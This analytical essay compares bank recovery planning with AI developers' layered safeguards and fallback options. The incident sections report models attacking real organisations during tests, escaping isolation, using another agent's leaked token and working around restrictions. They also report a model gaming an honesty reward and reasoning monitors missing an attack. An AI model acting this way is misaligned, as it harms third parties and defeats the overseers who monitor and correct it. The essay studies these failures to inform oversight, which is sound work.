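In 2009, 2020 and 2023, banks got through common shocks with public support. Some conclude that a system-wide crisis always needs a public backstop and that recovery plans should say so. The argument is strongest for liquidity. Arseneau and his co-authors estimate that up to $1.85 trillion of uninsured deposits were at risk in March 2023, and probably only a central bank could have replaced even a fraction of that within days. If plans stated how much public lending banks would need, authorities could also prepare it in advance instead of designing a programme over a weekend.

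But "always" is too strong, particularly for capital. Governments usually step in before anyone can see whether private investors would have provided enough.

The other side argues that banks prepare less if they can count on help, a form of moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the cost. *Emergency Lending and Moral Hazard* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2025) tested this with the BTFP by looking at what each bank had pledged to the discount window before the crisis. A bank that happened to have pledged government bonds could easily move them to the BTFP, whereas one that had pledged business loans could not. Simply comparing banks that used the programme with those that did not would have been misleading, because the users may have had more trouble raising money privately.

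Regulators were urging all banks to diversify their funding and prepare for emergencies. Banks with more access to the BTFP did less of both:

- They raised less from time deposits, wholesale lenders and other private sources.
- They held smaller reserves of cash and securities, and sold more securities even though the programme was meant to make sales unnecessary.
- They were less likely to add collateral at the discount window or to test borrowing from it.

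Some of this may be harmless, since a bank with a cheap one-year loan has less need for expensive deposits. That explains the failure to test the discount window less well, since a test costs little. The differences were also slightly larger at the end of 2024, when almost no BTFP loans remained. Kandrac and Schlusche, who also work at the Federal Reserve, accept that preventing a crisis can be worth the moral hazard, and they did not measure the benefit. They recommend permanent lending facilities and stronger rules for banks rather than new emergency programmes.

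Banning public support from recovery plans forces bankers to work out what they could do without it, which is a good reason to keep the ban, even though they may still expect support. The authorities can estimate the need for public support themselves. If ten banks each need capital of 2 but can raise only 1.2 each when all of them try, the total shortfall is 8. No single bank could calculate that figure, and publishing it in each bank's plan would only encourage the bank to rely on public support.

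More equity in advance would reduce the shortfall and make some other options work better. The imaginary bank gains from selling company loans only if they sell for more than about 93 per cent of book value, but a bank that still had a ratio of 12 per cent after its losses would gain at any price above 88 per cent.

Switzerland is deciding how much equity UBS should hold against its foreign subsidiaries. On 1 September, Swissinfo's *UBS scores interim win on capital buffer rules* (2026) reported that a parliamentary commission wanted to let the bank use AT1 bonds for part of this. Three weeks later, the upper house voted 29 to 16 to require UBS to hold CET1 capital equal to 90 per cent of the value of its stakes in them, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). The lower house's economic committee backed the same figure in November, according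 to *Lex UBS* (2026).

The mix of equity and AT1 bonds that a parent bank holds against a foreign subsidiary affects whether it can absorb a loss on selling it. Suppose the parent values the subsidiary at 10 and has to sell it for 4. If it holds 9 of equity against the subsidiary, it can absorb the loss of 6. If it holds 5 of equity and 4 of AT1 bonds, the loss uses up all 5 and takes another 1 from the equity behind the rest of the bank, unless a trigger has already converted the bonds into equity. Credit Suisse had this kind of problem when it tried to shrink its foreign subsidiaries.

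Equity does not stop a run, as Credit Suisse showed when it suffered one with a capital ratio above the regulatory minimum, so banks would still need collateral at the central bank to borrow against. If every bank had to raise more equity by the same early deadline, they would also compete for the same investors. With several years to comply, they could build up equity from profits instead.

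## Evidence that AI developers' safeguards can fail together

Banks' recovery options can fail together because many banks need the same buyers and investors at the same time. AI developers' safeguards seldom compete for shared resources like this, since a filter at one company works just as well when a competitor installs a similar one. The greater danger for developers is a common cause of failure, such as a flaw in a training method they all use or a mistake by a contractor they all hire.

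### The safeguards that developers share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can now carry out long tasks on computers. Developers commonly describe four kinds of safeguard in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

One safeguard is training on feedback. People compare a model's answers, a separate scoring model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model to give more answers like those. Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become a default part of training many language models. In a variant called RLAIF, another AI model judges the answers by a set of written rules.

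Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers (programs that recognise dangerous material) that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other systems look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

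Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, often another AI model, can read it for warning signs. OpenAI says that keeping this reasoning useful to monitors is a core goal of its research. Anthropic has tested monitors that search this reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour.

Finally, developers evaluate a model before release, often with help from outside firms or government institutes. They may switch off the filters for these tests to see what the model itself could do.

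Developers layer these safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists refusals learned in training, classifiers, and detection after the event.

### How one shared flaw changes the odds

Suppose each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance of a serious safeguard failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003 per cent. If 2 of those 5 percentage points instead come from a shared flaw that makes all five fail together, the chance is about 2 per cent.

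| | Independent failures | 2 points from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A given developer fails | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of the five fails | 23% | 16% |
| All five fail | 0.00003% | 2% |

The shared flaw makes it about 64,000 times more likely that all the developers fail together. No developer could detect this from its own record, because its own risk is 5 per cent with or without the flaw. The flaw also makes failures coincide more often, so it is less likely that at least one developer fails. Independence is therefore not an advantage in itself if a single failure could do enormous harm. It matters most to customers and governments that rely on at least one developer remaining dependable.

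The same arithmetic applies to the layers of safeguards within one company. In an example from Dung and Mai, a developer has ten techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10 per cent, ten times that of a single technique with a 1 per cent chance of failing.

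Showing that one developer's safeguards tend to fail together takes different evidence from showing that safeguards tend to fail at several developers at once. The same safeguard could fail at five developers on the same day without causing harm, because their other safeguards held. Or each developer's safeguards could fail together, but under different conditions from its competitors' safeguards.

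### Whether different techniques fail in the same conditions

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They asked whether each might fail in any of seven conditions:

- Safety costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't pay for it.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
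- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
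| RLAIF | An AI model judges them | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
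| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure conditions. A developer that adds AI feedback to human feedback therefore gains little protection under those five, much as a bank gains little from a second recovery option that needs the same buyers. All three techniques can be added to standard language model training at little cost, which helps explain why they have the same weaknesses.

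Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because at least one of them should still work in six of the seven conditions. But of the two, only debate protects against a model that pretends to share human goals, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

The counts are rough. The paper's table rates iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but its text says systems trained this way may be prone to both, which would raise the count from two to four. The ratings are judgements rather than experimental results, and they don't estimate how likely each condition is. If the five shared conditions are all rare, the overlap matters much less.

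Dung and Mai also left out filters, monitoring and evaluations, three of the four safeguards described above. They consider these safeguards promising additions to training, which works so differently. Their paper gives good reason to doubt that several kinds of feedback training amount to several layers of protection, but it doesn't show that all of a developer's safeguards would fail at once.

Safeguards can also be more alike than their designers intended. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others later found that the two methods had similar effects on how a model behaves.

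### Whether different developers' models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models from different companies. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
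| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM this added only about 2 percentage points, and accuracy made a bigger difference. The study's regression predicts that when two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they will pick the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, or about 74 per cent if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

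Random guessing is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even human students would probably agree on wrong answers more often than chance. The figures are therefore less useful for estimating how much of the agreement comes from shared flaws than for showing that errors become more alike as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. All 20 firms rejected about 20 per cent of applicants, compared with about 0.3 per cent if their rankings had been independent. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because every firm was filling the same job and not every applicant was necessarily suited to it. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on the other 19 firms to judge them independently.

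Goel and colleagues measured how often two models fail on the same questions, after allowing for how accurate they are. They started from an older measure:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, that is 9 percentage points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so the measure is 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent. The researchers refined the measure by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

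They applied it to 130 models, sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

This matters for safeguards because developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A Qwen judge, for example, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and one of Meta's Llama models as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. A developer that uses another company's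 model to check its own may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects.

Both studies date from the first half of 2025 and mostly used exam questions, so they are indirect evidence about the safeguards on today's models. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong is not necessarily less safe. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge they have not shown that similarity causes the judges' bias.

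*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in exact proportion. Part of this correlation comes from the way the study defines an error, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" every time would have errors with a correlation of 1, even if 50 per cent was the best forecast for every question. The figures therefore overstate how much the models' faults have in common.

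The evidence from programming is more convincing, because a program either passes a test or fails it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

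The vote still helped. If each program failed 10 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, a majority of five would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. With less than half of that improvement, the majority would fail more than 5 per cent of the time, but still less often than a single program.

Counting companies may be a misleading way to judge how diverse the industry is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends testing how models behave and checking whether similarities in their behavior predict actual failures. Customers can also concentrate the risk by choosing the same supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it.

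### What the 2026 test incidents had in common

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. OpenAI followed on 4 August, Meta on 6 August and Google on 18 September. These disclosures at first look like strong evidence that safeguards at different companies fail together.

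However, all the incidents happened in tests by one contractor, Irregular. In August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) linked the incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed the Google incidents involved the same security problems.

In these tests, a model has to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards.

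Irregular had also given one fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to this one scenario, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents, and the name contributed to only one. The unintended internet connection is more likely to be the common cause of the incidents.

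The models behaved differently once they were online.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Attacked the real company with the matching name in four runs | Continued, treating the company as part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Continued, repeatedly concluding that it was in a simulation |
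| Research model (Anthropic) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Gemini (Google) | Broke into three companies' systems | Stopped |

OpenAI's model attacked a real website that it had mistaken for part of the test. Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service, but Meta gave few details. Anthropic's research model may have stopped its attack partly by luck, because when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued.

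One contractor's mistake exposed four developers' models to the internet, which was a shared failure of pre-release evaluation. Monitoring of the tests also failed. The earliest known incident took place in January and Google's in May, but the developers did not learn of them until July or later. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have noticed sooner by watching the tests in real time. Irregular replied that such incidents are hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity.

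The incidents are much weaker evidence that the models share a flaw. Irregular had put all of them in the same misleading situation, and it said most leading models could easily break into the website with the matching name. The incidents also don't show whether filters at different companies would fail together, since Anthropic's models, for example, were running without their usual filters.

Anthropic later checked whether its own safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Its new monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The same false conclusion that caused the model's training to fail would therefore have caused the monitors to fail too. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks that Anthropic examined in depth. This was a small test by the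 developer itself, but it suggests that filters can add protection when training and reasoning monitors share a weakness.

To find out whether different companies' models share a tendency to attack real systems, a tester would have to run each model many times in the same scenario and compare how often each one does so. A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute comes closer to such a comparison. The institute had deliberately given models from two developers internet access, and it identified 19 events in which they went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved the other developer's models, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI did not report how many runs each developer's models had, so their rates could differ less than these counts do.

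That incident also linked the developers more directly, because one company's failure made another's easier. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's AI agent had left in public view. This would not have happened if the institute had tested the two models separately and offline.

### Differences between developers, and faster fixes

Models can behave considerably differently even when their developers use the same kinds of safeguard. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models. One company's models differed this much within a few months, so a shared method such as feedback training evidently doesn't determine how a model will behave. But 30 per cent is still high, and two models that each fail that often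 will sometimes fail together by chance.

More people also look for faults in a shared technique, and a fix can protect everyone who uses it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, so that incident had a different cause, but it led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July and has since fixed the known problems.

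Anthropic's review helped close a gap that had affected four companies. If each developer had used a different contractor with a different fault, Anthropic's discovery would have helped the others less, though it might still have prompted them to look for faults. The developers also made changes beyond fixing the faulty set-up. Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and it tests new models for the behaviour seen in the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced the first of these two changes within about a month.

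If extra scrutiny halved the risk from the shared flaw in the five-developer example, from 2 percentage points to 1, each developer's risk would fall from 5 to about 4 per cent. The chance of at least one failure would be about 15 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for five independent developers with a 5 per cent risk each. The chance that all five fail would still be about 1 per cent, 32,000 times the figure for the independent developers. A well-tested shared method can therefore be the better choice for preventing any failure, but a poor one for ensuring that at least one developer is still dependable if failures occur.

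How quickly developers can repair a shared flaw depends on where it is. Irregular could disable a faulty test within days of learning about it. Anthropic searched its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Adding more training on good behaviour reduced the problem, but every developer with the same flaw would have to retrain and retest its own model to make that kind of repair.

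## Whether AI developers' fallback options would survive a shared failure

A developer that finds a flaw in its training may need weeks or months to retrain its models, so it needs a safer option in the meantime. Suppose five leading developers all use AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, and researchers discover that the latest models have learned to leave those signs out. All five lose the same safeguard on the same day, and each has to decide what to do about the models its customers are using and the ones it is still training.

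The two tests for banks' recovery options also apply to AI developers' fallback options. An option fails from a common cause if it has the same flaw as the safeguard it replaces. It fails from crowding if it would work for one developer but not for five at once.

### The options developers have

The closest thing to a list of AI developers' fallback options is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. The signatory must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

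Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 covers filters, special access for trusted users and delays to development or release.

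A bank's recovery plan estimates how much each option would bring in and how long it would take. Anthropic's policy has no such estimates, so the best evidence on its fallback options is what developers have already done.

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Restrict access | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October 2026 |
| Withdraw a model and bring back an earlier one | OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively |
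| Return to an earlier point in training | Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026 |
| Add another safeguard | OpenAI and Anthropic both built new monitors in summer 2026 |
| Pause training | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in summer 2026 |

### Restricting access

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

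This option holds up well in a shared failure, because a model without a connection can't reach a real website, however badly its training went. But the isolation can fail, as it did in July when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test. If several developers relied on the same isolation software, one flaw in it could let models escape at all of them.

Five developers could cut off their models' internet access on the same day without interfering with one another. But they would all lose the same information about how models behave online. Offline tests reveal less about that behavior, and if every developer stopped live tests, none would have live results from the others to learn from.

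In July, Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. This is only weak evidence about whether a developer would restrict a product, because tests are easy to stop and no customer lost a service. Restricting a product that companies use for their daily work would cost the developer revenue, and some customers would move to a competitor with looser rules.

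### Withdrawing models that customers depend on

Withdrawing a model also works whatever the flaw is, as long as the developer controls every copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can't recall the model.

Crowding is a serious problem when AI developers withdraw their models, because customers need another provider with spare capacity. Consider a hypothetical market in which each of five providers serves 20 per cent of customers and has enough computing capacity to serve a quarter more than it does now. If one withdraws its models, the other four can take all its customers. If two withdraw, 40 per cent of the market needs a new provider, but the remaining three have room for only 15 per cent of the market. If all five withdraw, nobody can switch.

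The real margin may be smaller. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity. Customers leaving another provider that month could not have bought the plan. A developer that had withdrawn its models could rent its idle computers to competitors, but arranging this would take time.

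When many banks turn to the same market at once, each gets less from its own fallback option, whereas developers that withdraw their models together each get the full safety benefit. Much of the harm from a withdrawal falls on their customers, some of whom use AI for security. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If every provider withdrew at once, companies could lose some of their defences while attackers kept using models with published weights.

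### Going back to an earlier model

A developer can roll back a flawed model to an earlier one so that customers can keep working. Each developer has its own earlier model, so one developer's rollback doesn't hinder another's. However, the earlier model may have the same flaw.

In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks. This worked because the problem was recent and visible. Going back three days would not help with a flaw in a method that developers had used for years, such as training on human feedback.

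A developer could test its saved versions one by one to find out when the flaw appeared, but only with a test that can detect it. In the five-developer example, the monitors have failed, so a lack of warnings about an earlier model is little evidence that it lacks the flaw.

Older models aren't always safer. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than two newer Claude models. An older model may still be the better choice if it is less capable, because it could do less damage with the same flaw.

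### Adding a second safeguard

A second safeguard is useful if it catches what the first one misses. Anthropic's filters would have blocked the Mythos 5 attack that its reasoning monitors would have missed. A developer whose reasoning monitors had failed would therefore do better to strengthen its filters than to add another reasoning monitor.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI built after the summer's incidents. Classifiers check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't rule out a critical alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. When a model tries to escape from a test, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the attempt before it takes effect, ends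 the task and alerts a person.

If models had learned to hide their intentions in their written reasoning, OpenAI's investigators would lose one source of evidence but could still examine the models' actions. The classifiers might also still work. But both companies rely on AI to recognise dangerous behaviour, so a model that also learned to disguise its actions might get past both systems.

Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors in training and evaluation. Without extra computers, a developer with that overhead could do only about 83 per cent as much work. One developer could rent more capacity, but five doing so at once would compete for the same chips and data centres. They could all avoid that competition by doing less research.

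### The queue for outside reviewers

Outside reviewers are the nearest equivalent to the insurer that ten banks all hope will buy their subsidiaries, because several AI developers may need the same reviewer at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. OpenAI also brought in another group, Redwood Research. If five developers needed reviews at once and METR could review one a month, the last would wait four months for its review to begin.

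Anthropic's conditions for who can review its risk reports reduce the number of possible reviewers. Reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and can't have a financial interest in the company. They also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The conditions are sensible, but Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet.

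A queue would delay independent confirmation that a repair had worked, but a developer could still restrict or withdraw a model while it waited. In some cases, it could also return the model to use before that confirmation arrived. Anthropic, for example, requires a full external review only when a report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. If a developer restarted without waiting, outsiders would have only its own assurance that the model was safe.

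Sharing a reviewer also has an advantage, because someone who has examined a flaw at one company can recognise it at the next. Five reviews of the same flaw should therefore take less work than five unrelated ones. Automated searches can also help. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search far too large for people to do by hand.

Specialists inside the companies are scarce too, but a developer can reassign its own staff. By spring 2026, Anthropic was finding faulty training tasks faster than its staff could review or fix them. It stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Competitors could reassign their own engineers without taking anyone from Anthropic, but if they all tried to hire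 more specialists at once, the companies might then take staff from one another.

### Pausing training is easier together

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A pause works against any flaw that comes from training, but it does not change models already in use.

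A recovery option usually works better for a bank if its competitors don't use it, but an AI developer is better off pausing when its competitors do too, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one with a more capable model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement in the industry that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk starting one alone. If all five developers paused, none would fall behind the others. The same is partly true of withdrawing models. If every developer withdrew its models, customers couldn't switch to a competitor, but they could be left without a service they need.

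The two pauses came within weeks of each other, which is mildly encouraging. But they were short and covered only part of the companies' training, so they reveal little about whether competitors would stay paused for six months. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

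### Clauses that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that policy with a less firm one in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were racing ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

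Anthropic's current policy ties its commitments to what competitors are doing. The commitments concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as ones that can replace its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
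- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their safety and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

If several developers had highly capable models and all lost the same safeguard, Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and its competitors could no longer argue strongly that their models were safe. Neither commitment to delay would apply, even though the risk had gone up. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its managers.

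The policy also allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, the risk its models add to the unavoidable risk from other developers' models. This argument can become stronger as every model becomes more dangerous. In the table, each developer has the same independent chance of causing a disaster, and only the chance of at least one disaster matters.

| Each developer's risk | Chance of a disaster with five developers | With four | Added by the fifth |
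|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 3.1 points |

If five developers each have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, each adds less to the total risk than if they each had a 5 per cent chance, because one of the others would probably cause a disaster anyway. All five could use this argument to justify carrying on, although stopping together would remove the entire risk.

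Anthropic limits how it can use the argument. If the risk across the industry is high, it has to admit this, compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The argument also depends on the word "unavoidably", because if five developers could agree to stop, each could no longer call the risk from the other four unavoidable.

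Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a good argument against an unconditional promise to stop, but it is weaker in a shared failure, when every developer has the same evidence of danger and some may be looking for others to stop with them.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves a narrower right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective. If this means more protective than the competitor's, and every developer followed the same rule, they couldn't keep undercutting one another, because two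 developers can't each be more protective than the other. A developer without such a rule could still lead the rest to lower their safeguards towards its own level.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI's clause would apply to a competitor whose safeguards were comparable at release and failed later. OpenAI may also change the clause, since it was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

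### Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank can calculate how far selling a subsidiary at a given price would raise its CET1 ratio, but there is no way to calculate how much safety a developer regains by adding a filter or returning to last year's model. Developers can measure how often a filter stops known attacks, but those figures may not hold for new attacks and can't be combined into a single total. A supervisor therefore couldn't add up developers' fallback options as the EBA does for banks with overall recovery capacity (ORC), though it could identify which developers rely on the same reviewer or the same type of monitor.

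Developers also have no lender of last resort. The Federal Reserve could lend to many banks at once in March 2023, but no authority can create a reliable safeguard over a weekend and give it to five companies. A government could instead ask every developer to stop at the same time so that none would fall behind, much as the ECB asked banks not to pay dividends in 2020.

A developer can also have more time than a bank to fix a problem, but less pressure to start. A bank that ignores its problems may run out of money within days, as SVB did. A developer with a broken safeguard can keep selling its model, perhaps for years, if the resulting harm falls mainly on other people or hasn't happened yet.

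### Shared limits on capability

The main proposals for joint action would limit how capable models can become before safeguards catch up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed people's abilities. A developer would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty.

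OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures even though they help competitors see where it stands.

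Perplexity would give developers a common measure, but it measures a model's capability rather than its safety. It is more like a bank's total assets than its capital ratio. A limit based on perplexity is useful only alongside a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that capable.

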